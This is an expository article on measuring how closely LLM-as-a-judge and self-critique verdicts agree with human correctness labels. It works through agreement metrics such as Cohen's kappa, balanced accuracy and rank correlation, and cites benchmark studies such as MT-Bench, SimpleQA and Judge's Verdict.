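# How accurately language models' self-critique and judge scores track human judgements of correctness

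## What is compared when a model's grade is checked against a person's?

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to questions or instructions. Developers compare these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the replies. Since 2023, they have often used another language model to score the replies. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the judge as a capable model that evaluates the outputs of other models or its own. When a model assesses its own answer, the practice is called self-critique.

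Model judges are cheap and fast, but their grades are useful only to the extent that they match what competent people would decide. Researchers test this by comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels, which are one person's verdicts, or the consensus of several people, on the same answers. The meaning of the resulting percentage agreement depends on what the people and the judge were each grading, which is not always the same thing.

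### Why matching strings fails

Older question-answering benchmarks needed no judge. Each question came with a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers took as correct, and a short script checked whether the model's reply matched it exactly. If the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and the reference answer is "Mary Shelley", the script marks the reply "Mary Shelley, published in 1818" wrong because the two strings differ.

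The F1 score gives partial credit, but it can score a right answer and a wrong one almost the same. It treats both texts as bags of words and takes the harmonic mean of the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply. The *Frankenstein* reply has five words, of which two match, so the shares are 2/5 and 2/2 and F1 is 0.57. "Percy Shelley", which names Mary Shelley's husband, gets 1/2 on both counts and an F1 of 0.50. Changing 1818 to 1820 in the first reply would make the date wrong but leave its F1 at 0.57.

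*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compared exact match with human judgement on answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from a popular benchmark. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. With worked examples in its prompt, the same model came second from last under exact match and first under human judgement, so exact match got the ranking wrong as well as the scores. Of the 493 correct answers that exact match missed, about half meant the same as the reference in other words ("B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar"). Many of the rest gave a date or place at a different level of detail, or a valid item missing from the reference list.

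Exact match also rejects many correct answers from newer models. In *CulturalRiddles*, a benchmark of riddles in 51 languages, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that it missed about 47% of the answers that reviewers or judges finally scored correct. Hand-written matching rules can handle some of the variation. But when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", a model may write "the FBI", "F.B.I." or a slightly misspelt full name. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that rules for such cases accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones, whereas a judge recognises the equivalence.

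A judge that compares replies with a benchmark's answer key will still underrate the model if a question has several correct answers and the key lists only one or two, as *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) notes.

### What a judge reads and what it returns

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes the full text of a typical judge prompt. The paper's benchmark, SimpleQA, has 4,326 short factual questions. The prompt begins with the task, which is to look at a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and grade the model's answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". It then gives worked examples of each grade and rules for awkward cases. A misspelt name passes if it is clearly the same name. A number must be right to the last significant figure of the reference,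 so if the reference is "120k", 124k passes and 113k fails. A script adds the question, the reference and the model's answer at the end, and the judge returns a single letter, A, B or C.

The script then counts the letters. With *c* correct, *i* incorrect and *n* unattempted answers, SimpleQA reports the share correct overall, *c*/(*c*+*i*+*n*), and the share correct among attempts, *c*/(*c*+*i*). It also reports a combined score, the harmonic mean of the two, 2*c*/(2*c*+2*i*+*n*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and 36.1% incorrectly and left 35.0% unattempted, so it was correct on 44.5% of attempts and had a combined score of 35.0.

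Later steps in the calculation don't correct the judge's wrong grades. If the judge passes an answer that a person labelled wrong (a false acceptance), the tested model's score rises exactly as it would for a right answer. If the judge fails an answer that a person labelled correct (a false rejection), the score falls.

The wording of the grading rules also changes the score. The original SimpleQA prompt marks a reply as incorrect if it wavers between the right pair of names and some wrong ones. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, instead counts a hedged reply that offers several candidates without settling on one as not attempted. Each such reply moves from *i*, which counts twice in the denominator, to *n*, which counts once, so the combined score rises even though the model's replies are the same.

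### The grading set-ups

SimpleQA uses single-answer grading, where the judge sees one answer at a time. The judge can give a category, as in SimpleQA, or a number. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) prompted the judge for a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Its verdict can depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count a win only if the two verdicts agree. Single scores can also be converted into pairwise verdicts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026)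 does this by checking which answer scored higher. Pairwise verdicts can't be converted into single scores, because a judge's preference for one answer doesn't show whether it considers either answer right.

Both set-ups can include a reference answer or leave it out. Without one, the judge has only the question, the answer and whatever it learned in training. That is enough for a question about *Frankenstein*, but it may be too little for a SimpleQA question about the date a country album was certified gold.

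A rubric replaces the overall impression with stated criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the judge awards points on exam questions against defined criteria and levels. Rubrics vary considerably in how detailed they are. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) graded the completeness of medical answers with a three-point scale for the severity of omissions, a five-point scale that describes the potential for harm at each level, and a checklist written for the particular question. The judge marks each checklist item as met or not met, and the score is the fraction met.

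Claim-by-claim checking splits up the answer rather than the criteria. A claim is a single statement taken from a longer answer so that a judge or a person can check it alone. The judge prompt in *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) has the model list the answer's factual claims, then look for support for each one in a set of source texts. The score is the share of claims with support. The *Frankenstein* reply contains two claims, that Mary Shelley wrote the book and that it appeared in 1818. The reply scores one half when checked against the reference answer alone.

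Self-critique can take any of these forms, with the same model writing and grading the answer. A simpler version has no separate grading step. Wei and colleagues asked models to give, with each answer, a confidence between 0% and 100% that it was correct. This version compares the stated confidence with the share of answers that were correct.

### Preference, factual correctness and faithfulness

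A human label in one of these studies may record that a person preferred one answer to another, that the answer is true, or that a given text supports it. "Agreement with humans" can refer to any of these.

Preference is the human judgement least closely tied to correctness, because correctness is only one of several things people consider when choosing between answers. Someone comparing "Mary Shelley" with "Mary Shelley, published in 1818" as answers to "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" may favour the longer one because it is more informative or the shorter one because it sticks to the question, and neither choice is a mistake. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large collection of human choices between model answers, 49.4% of the annotators' written reasons contain a word associated with correctness, even with "complete" and "informative" counted as such words.

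Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that answers should be judged first on whether they follow the instruction, then on whether they are factually and logically correct, and on style only if they are equal on both counts. They worry that people who must judge hard material quickly will reverse this order and pick whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible.

An answer is factually correct if what it says is true of the world, and faithful if a particular text, such as a source document or the reference answer, supports it. The two are easy to confuse because they usually lead to the same grade. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define the difference precisely in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. An answer fails a faithfulness criterion if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails a factual-correctness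 criterion only if the reference contradicts one of its claims, or if one of its specific claims (a date, a name, a number) is false. The criteria therefore differ on claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts.

| Answer to "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" | Exact match | F1 | Faithful to the reference "Mary Shelley" | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | yes | 1.00 | yes | yes |
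| Mary Shelley, published in 1818 | no | 0.57 | no | yes |
| Mary Shelley, published in 1820 | no | 0.57 | no | no |
| Percy Shelley | no | 0.50 | no | no |

The last two columns differ only in the second row, but models often elaborate, so real data contain many such cases. Checking claim by claim does not remove the problem, because someone still has to decide what to check each claim against. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) addresses this by labelling each claim twice, once for where it came from and once for whether it is correct. In its example, a model describes a neighbourhood from a short data brief. The model correctly names the neighbourhood, though the name isn't in the brief, and gets the number of restaurants wrong even though the brief states it. A single faithfulness score would count both as the same kind of failure.

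Judge prompts differ in how they treat claims that the reference lacks, and often cover them in only half a sentence. One of SimpleQA's examples of a correct answer adds the birth dates of Obama's daughters, which aren't in the reference, so adding the correct date, "published in 1818", would pass. The wrong date, "published in 1820", would arguably also pass under SimpleQA's definition of a correct answer, because it contradicts nothing in the reference (though a line elsewhere in the prompt, about hedged answers, does rule out incorrect information). Under the shorter prompt in *Cortex* (2026), any answer that adds a false claim fails. This is stricter and closer to factual correctness, but the judge then needs the book's publication date, which the reference doesn't give.

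Valjakka and colleagues tested how the choice of criterion affects measured agreement. They collected human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers and had seven judges grade the same answers using differently worded prompts. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking the judge to assess factual correctness instead of faithfulness brought its verdicts closer to the human labels and reduced the excess of false rejections. Some apparent judge errors therefore occur because the judge and the people applied different criteria. Faithfulness is still the right criterion for a summary, where including a true statement from outside the source document is a fault.

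### The MT-Bench result of 2023

Several groups had tried GPT-4 as a grader by the spring of 2023, but Zheng and colleagues reported that nobody had studied the practice systematically. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including creative writing, roleplay and mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties. When ties are included, and GPT-4's verdicts that changed with the order of the answers are counted as ties, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people. Random voting would give 33%.

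The 85% figure helped language models gain acceptance as judges. Later benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and WildBench, built on the same approach. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) observes that the judge in each is justified by its correlation with human preference.

The result is a sound measurement of preference, with some qualifications. It averages over easy and hard comparisons, with agreement ranging from about 70% when the two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better. GPT-4's apparent lead over people is also partly due to how agreement was calculated. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three voters. Measured against the majority vote, individual people reached 90% agreement and GPT-4 reached 85%, although each person's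 own vote counted towards the majority.

GPT-4's agreement with the voters does not establish that it could tell true answers from false ones. The voters had instructions much like GPT-4's prompt, to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail and then cast one vote. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this combines accuracy with the other criteria. One question was to write a travel blog about Hawaii, where there is hardly any correctness to agree about. The votes were also fairly tentative, since people who had disagreed with GPT-4 were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases after seeing its reasoning.

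GPT-4 did much worse on a small, direct test of correctness in the same paper. On ten mathematics questions, each run in both orders, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. One question asked for the total price of some books. GPT-4 wrote out 100 + 90 + 90 and gave the sum as 295, the figure in one of the answers it was grading. When given the question separately, it got 280. The failures fell to 6 of 20 when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 of 20 when it saw its own independent solution as a reference. Ten questions are very few and GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the test shows that a judge can match people's preferences well and still accept wrong answers, so a study of preference cannot replace a study of correctness. Even the reference solutions that voters could consult on some mathematics and reasoning questions were not a reliable standard,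 since Krumdick and colleagues later found errors in them.

### What a meta-evaluation needs

Testing an evaluation method against human labels is called meta-evaluation. It starts with a set of questions and answers from known models. Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions from three datasets and kept the same three models' answers to each, so that they could compare judges across models on identical questions. A result from such a sample describes those kinds of questions and answers, and may not hold for longer answers or stronger models.

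People then need to label the items under a written rule. Krumdick and colleagues had three annotators grade each answer and told them to mark it wrong if any part of it was wrong. Valjakka's annotators first compared the answer with the reference, then went to outside sources if that did not settle a claim. At least some items need labels from two people working separately, because the natural standard for the judge's agreement with people is how often people agree with each other. Wei and colleagues did not collect such labels when they checked the SimpleQA judge. They read 300 graded answers, disagreed with two of the verdicts, and said that this was not a formal study.

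The judge must grade the same items as the human annotators, by the same rule, and give its verdicts in the same form. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three annotators applied the judge's three-way criteria, so the comparison is direct. DeLucia and colleagues first had to convert scores on several scales into "complete" or "incomplete", which meant choosing a cut-off for each scale.

The last step is to measure agreement. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Most studies add Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes the whole procedure in an appendix. Four annotators labelled 48 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. On the 35 answers that remained after exclusions, the judge agreed with the annotators' majority 82.9% of the time, with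 a kappa of 0.70. The average pair of annotators agreed 77.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. Nearly all of the judge's disagreements with the majority were false rejections.

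## How is agreement measured?

Raw agreement is still the usual measure of a judge's quality. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) lists fourteen earlier works that used it. But a single percentage doesn't show which kind of mistake the judge makes, or how often it would have matched the human label without reading the answers. Several other measures recover part of that information. When the verdict is either correct or incorrect, they are all calculated from the same four numbers, so one published table can illustrate them all.

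### Four numbers from a legal benchmark

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations that people sent to the National Fire Agency, with the agency's official replies as reference answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered the questions and graded its own answers against the official replies, so this is self-critique with a reference answer. Two of the researchers also rated the answers, and the agreement between their ratings was a kappa of 0.88.

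| | Human label: correct | Human label: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Raw agreement is the sum of the two cells where the judge and the human agree, 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3%. The remaining 11.7% contains twelve false rejections for every false acceptance. Chae and colleagues found that the false rejections came mostly where the official reply was short and the model's answer was more detailed.

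Papers report these errors either as shares of all items or as error rates, which are shares of the answers that people called correct or wrong. The two are easy to mix up. False rejections are 10.8% of all items but 10.8/72.0 = 15% of the answers that people called correct. False acceptances are 0.9% of all items and 0.9/28.0 = 3% of the answers that people called wrong. The error rates are more useful to someone with a different set of answers, because they don't depend directly on how many of the answers were right.

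Cohen's kappa asks how much better the judge did than blind grading would have done. Suppose the judge had handed out its verdicts at random, in the same proportions as before. Judge and human would then both have chosen "correct" on 0.621 × 0.720 = 0.447 of the items, and both "incorrect" on 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.106. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.553, and

kappa = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance) = (0.883 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.74.

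The judge's agreement was therefore about three-quarters of the way from the level of blind grading to perfect agreement. According to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), a kappa above 0.8 is usually considered strong and one above 0.6 moderate, though opinions vary.

Correcting for chance matters because a judge can agree often with human labels without assessing the answers. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the human label on 72% of these items. Its chance agreement would also be 72%, so its kappa would be 0. This makes 72% a better baseline than zero for the 88.3% agreement.

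### Balanced accuracy and macro-F1

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers that the judge passes and the share of wrong answers that it fails. Here that is (85% + 97%)/2, or 0.91. Any judge that ignores the answers gets 0.50.

Macro-F1 uses the same harmonic mean as the word-overlap score, but applies it to verdicts instead of words. For the verdict "correct", it combines the share of answers the judge passed that were correct (61.2/62.1) with the share of correct answers that the judge passed (61.2/72.0), which gives 0.91. The same calculation for "incorrect" gives 0.82, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.87.

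These measures respond differently when the mix of answers changes. In the last column below, the judge has the same error rates as in the legal study but grades a stronger model that gets 95% of the questions right.

| Measure | The legal study's judge | A judge that passes everything | Same error rates, 95% of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 88.3% | 72.0% | 85.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0 | 0.35 |
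| Macro-F1 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Model's score, judge minus human | −9.9 points | +28.0 points | −14.1 points |

Kappa halves although the judge is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Only balanced accuracy stays put, and for this reason Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing between judges. Their argument starts from what a judge does to a model's score. If a share *x* of the model's answers is truly correct, the judge will report

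*y* = (1 − false-rejection rate) × *x* + false-acceptance rate × (1 − *x*).

Two models that differ by some amount in *x* will then differ in *y* by that amount times (1 − false-rejection rate − false-acceptance rate). This multiplier is called Youden's J, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For the legal judge it is 0.82, so two models that are truly 10 points apart would appear about 8 points apart. (Running the formula backwards is one way to correct a score with known error rates.)

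One of their examples shows how badly the other measures can mislead. Two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 replies, 83 of which were violations. The first judge caught 63 and raised 133 false alarms; the second caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge scores higher on raw agreement (90% to 85%) and on macro-F1, while the first scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). A judge that never reported a violation would have scored 92% on raw agreement, higher than both.

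Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between judges. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best in 75% of them, and raw agreement did so in 68%. However, the simulation gave each judge the same error rates on every model's answers. Their formula holds under that condition, but real judges often violate it. Balanced accuracy also weights both kinds of error equally, so it doesn't show that the legal judge marks the model down by 10 points.

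### When errors on single answers cancel

The last row of that table gives the net error in the judge's score for a model. False acceptances raise the score and false rejections lower it, so the error is 0.9 − 10.8 = −9.9 points. If the judge's mistakes on 11.7% of answers had been split evenly between the two kinds, raw agreement would still have been 88.3%, but the model's score would have been exactly right.

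In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), thirteen judges used reference answers to grade nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Some judges had more than 90% raw agreement with humans but still gave a model a score over 10 points away from the human one. Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but pools the two raters' proportions before calculating chance agreement, was a better guide to how close the scores would be. When it was above 0.80, the judges' scores were within about 5 points of the human ones.

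A biased judge may still rank models well enough if it is biased against all of them to the same degree. Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking matches the human one. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that the judge and humans put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine models make 36 pairs, so if two pairs are reversed, tau is (34 − 2)/36 = 0.89. Spearman's rho uses the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. For *n* models without ties, it is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). Both range from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

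Thakur and colleagues tested a crude script that marks an answer correct if it contains a reference answer. The script ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rho of 0.99, although its pi was only 0.64. Llama-3 70B, the judge with the best pi, ranked the models less well. The script made more mistakes, but they were spread more evenly across the models.

A judge that often disagrees with humans on single verdicts may still rank systems much as they do, but this varies greatly from judge to judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges compared nine chat systems on 4,000 pairs of replies, each with a human vote. The votes record preference, not correctness, but agreement is calculated the same way. Kappa on single verdicts was low for every judge, from 0.05 to 0.30. Two judges, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, still ranked the systems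 with a tau of 0.89 against the human ranking, while GPT-6 Luna, with the kappa of 0.05, had a tau of only 0.17. Averaging over many verdicts removes random disagreements but not a consistent bias, and Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more strongly than the voters did.

Some studies calculate correlation over single answers instead of whole systems, and this correlation can overstate how closely a judge agrees with people. A judge that scores every answer one point below the human score correlates perfectly with the human scores but never matches them. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges passed a correlation threshold of 0.80, but only 27 of those 36 also passed a comparison with human annotators on kappa, which averaged 0.80 between pairs of annotators.

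### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest comparison of these measures, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), uses about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges released up to April 2026. The judges compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench uses human preferences as labels. In JudgeBench (Tan and colleagues), one answer in each pair is objectively correct. RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

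On MT-Bench, kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points below raw agreement for every judge. The best kappa was 0.51, from a judge with 85% raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't account for all of it. With three roughly equal categories (first answer, second answer, tie), chance agreement is about one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because raw agreement excludes every comparison that people called a tie, while the labels used for kappa include them. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement with ties counted was 66%, which gives a kappa of 0.49 at the same chance level, close to what the newer judges get. By that estimate, ties and the chance correction each account for about half of the gap.

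The average gap was smaller on the other two benchmarks, about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. When a benchmark has two equally common options, chance agreement is one half and the gap equals the share of items the judge gets wrong. A large gap on such a benchmark therefore only means that the judge made many mistakes.

The changes in ranking are more informative. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Its raw agreement on MT-Bench was 84.1%, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6's 84.8%. On JudgeBench, Claude picked the correct answer 95.6% of the time and Llama 66.4%, where guessing would get about 50%. Some of the changes in rank are noise, because the MT-Bench kappas are all between 0.38 and 0.51 and tiny differences move a judge several places. But the 29-point gap between Claude and Llama on JudgeBench isn't noise, and no one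 could have predicted it from the MT-Bench figures.

Norman and colleagues also ran judges several times on the same items. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. It also had the strongest position bias. When given each pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose it 50% of the time. On JudgeBench, swapping the answers changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so repeatability is not evidence of accuracy.

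Agreement between judges is weak evidence for much the same reason. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked three judges and three senior law students to rate how thoroughly a model had reasoned about human-rights cases. The judges agreed with one another more than the students did, but their scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. The students' ratings were so inconsistent that no judge could have matched them very closely.

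### The objection to kappa

The same study has an extreme example of what critics dislike about kappa. The students also marked whether the model's reasoning included each of four standard legal steps. They disagreed on only 11 of 240 items, and the average pair of students agreed 97% of the time, but a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.14.

Kappa was low because almost every step was present. Two people who each mark "present" about 98% of the time will agree on 96.4% of items by chance. That leaves only 3.6 points for agreement beyond chance, and the students reached about half a point. This is known as the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that when one category dominates, small changes in the data can swing kappa over a wide range, even below zero. The paradox can also reverse a comparison. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), two model judges agreed with each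 other on 90.8% of one dataset and 83.7% of another, yet kappa was lower on the first (0.45 against 0.49).

Some researchers therefore leave kappa out. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided, and reports raw agreement along with two alternatives to kappa. One of them, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement for two categories as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average share of items put in the first category. This estimate is small when one category dominates, whereas kappa's is large. On the students' data, AC1 is about 0.97.

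Two chance-corrected measures thus give 0.14 and 0.97 for the same ratings. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement is never observed and always comes from a model of how raters would behave. It also cites a warning that AC1 measures something different from kappa and can't simply replace it. Collot and colleagues go further and argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant if the human label is the truth. Their argument is reasonable when the labels are very reliable, but weaker when the humans are themselves uncertain.

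The low kappa in the court study correctly reflects that the items barely tested the students, though it doesn't show that the students were careless. The published figures imply that no step was marked absent by all three. The 97% agreement therefore shows that they could recognise a step that was present, but it is almost no evidence that they would notice a missing one. Three people who ticked "present" without reading would have scored 100%. The same problem will affect judges more often as models improve, because a set of mostly correct answers contains few chances to catch a false acceptance.

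No single figure fully describes agreement, so the simplest remedy is to publish the number of answers in each of four groups: those that both the judge and people called correct, those that both called wrong, those that only the judge called correct, and those that only people called correct. Readers can then calculate any of the measures and see when a false-acceptance rate is based on only a handful of wrong answers. If there is only room for a few numbers, a study should report raw agreement, the share of answers that people called correct, the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, and kappa both between the judge and people and between two people on the same items. A study that uses a judge to score or rank models should also report the difference between judge and human scores for each model, the rank correlation, and the number of models ranked. Studies that use pairwise grading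 should also report the share of verdicts that change with the order of the answers.

### How much agreement varies by task

Even a full set of agreement figures describes only the task on which it was measured. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models as judges on 20 datasets with over 70,000 human-labelled items. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, is unrelated to Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench. GPT-4o had the highest average kappa, at only 0.28, and its individual results ranged from near-human agreement to worse than chance.

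| What people judged | Dataset | GPT-4o's kappa | Single annotator against the pooled human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer follows an instruction | LLMBar-natural | 0.84 | not available |
| Whether a summary is faithful to its source | QAGS | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning in school mathematics solutions | ROSCOE-GSM8K | 0.59 | not available |
| Whether a sentence is acceptable English | CoLa | 0.34 | not available |
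| Quality of replies in a conversation | Topical Chat | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of a chatbot's replies | DICES-990 | −0.24 | 0.27 |

The tasks closest to checking correctness are in the upper half, which is encouraging, but the differences only partly reflect skill. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, which varies between datasets. The safety results are also very low because models often refused to grade sensitive material or gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each missing verdict with a random one.

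Results can differ just as much within a task. On English-to-German translations, GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with human ratings from 2020 and 0.22 with ratings from 2023.

Measured agreement also depends on whose ratings are used. On datasets with graded scores, all 11 models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts, but the two groups had mostly rated different material, which could explain the difference. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared the groups on 1,600 summaries that both had rated and found the opposite. One judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since their combined ratings were reliable, and the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the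 judge's scores did.

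## How accurate are judges that are given a reference answer?

A judge that is given a reference answer does not need to know the subject. It only has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, and on short factual answers good judges now do this about as consistently as people do. Agreement with human judgements drops when the model's answer contains material that the reference lacks, because the judge has nothing to compare that material with.

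### Short answers with one right result

Some of the best figures come from *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, in which Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) trained classifiers to predict which of a model's answers are wrong. They needed a correctness label for every answer, so they had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap Google model, label the short answers by comparing them with references. Two members of their team then graded 400 of these answers against the same references, without seeing the judge's labels. The sample covered two mathematics datasets (BigMath and OpenR1), a reading-comprehension dataset (DROP), SimpleQA, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

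| Dataset (80 answers each) | Agreement between the two people | Judge and first person | Judge and second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 98.8% | 98.8% | 97.5% |
| OpenR1 | 98.8% | 100% | 98.8% |
| DROP | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| HotpotQA | 92.5% | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| SimpleQA | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| All 400 | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Kappa, all 400 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

On these answers, replacing either person with the judge would have changed very little. Even on HotpotQA, where agreement was lowest, the judge nearly always agreed with the first person, so most of the disagreement was between the two people. Gemini had written half of the 400 answers and showed no sign of favouring them. Its kappa with the first person was 0.97 on its own answers and 0.98 on GPT-4o's, although 200 answers from each model are too few to reveal a small bias.

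The team's sampling makes the kappas higher than they would be in ordinary use. From each dataset and each answering model, the team took 20 answers that the judge had passed and 20 that it had failed, and for a given rate of disagreement, kappa is highest when the two verdicts are equally common. The judge passed 93% of Gemini's HotpotQA answers. If people overturned 2.5% of the judge's passes and 2.5% of its fails, kappa would be 0.95 on an even sample but only about 0.83 on an ordinary batch of those answers.

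A more basic limit is that the people and the judge all compared each answer with the same reference. Where a reference was incomplete or wrong, they could all agree on a wrong label. The check therefore shows that the judge can match answers to references, but not how often the resulting labels are true.

The 80 SimpleQA answers in Chauhan and colleagues' sample are still useful, because the benchmark's makers checked their own judge only informally. The two people agreed on all 80 answers, and the judge disagreed with them on two. This result is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from well under 1% to almost 9%. A rate near the top of that range could reverse the order of two models whose scores are a few points apart.

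### Partial credit

*Judge's Verdict* makes the same kind of comparison on messier material. It uses 1,994 answers to questions about a range of material, including technical support, company documents, and PDFs with tables and charts. Three trained annotators gave each answer 1 if it fully addressed the question, 0.5 if it covered part of it, and 0 if it failed or conflicted with the facts. Each judge graded every answer twice on a matching three-level scale, with the order of the answer and the reference swapped the second time, and its final score was the average of the two grades.

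The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.80. The best judge, Mixtral 8x22B, reached 0.81, GPT-4.1 reached 0.79 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.77. The leading judges again did about as well as people, but people agreed with one another less than they had in the 400-answer check. Half marks probably explain part of this lower agreement, because annotators can agree about what an answer gets right and still differ over whether it deserves 0.5 or 1.

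Newer models weren't reliably better at matching human scores. When the paper ranked 54 judges by how closely their scores correlated with the average human score, Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, came first (0.88) and GPT-5-chat came 33rd (0.81). A more capable model may still score partly correct answers differently from the annotators.

The paper also calls four judges "super-consistent" because their kappas were more than one standard deviation above the human average. That label deserves little weight, because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, and one judge got the label with a kappa of 0.804 while GPT-4.5 did not with 0.806.

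### True details that the reference omits

Under the two criteria that Valjakka and colleagues define, an answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference fails on faithfulness but not on factual correctness. If the reference is true, every answer that fails on factual correctness also fails on faithfulness, because the reference can't support a claim that is false or that contradicts it. A judge that applied the faithfulness criterion perfectly would therefore make mistakes only by rejecting factually correct answers, and would never pass an answer that people had correctly failed for a factual error.

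The study's 900 answers came from three small open models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The questions came from HotpotQA, the trivia collection TriviaQA, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second independently labelled 300 of them. They agreed on 90.3% of those 300, with a kappa of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.88). The judges were evaluated against the first annotator's labels only. An answer such as "I am not sure" counts as correct, because only false claims count as errors.

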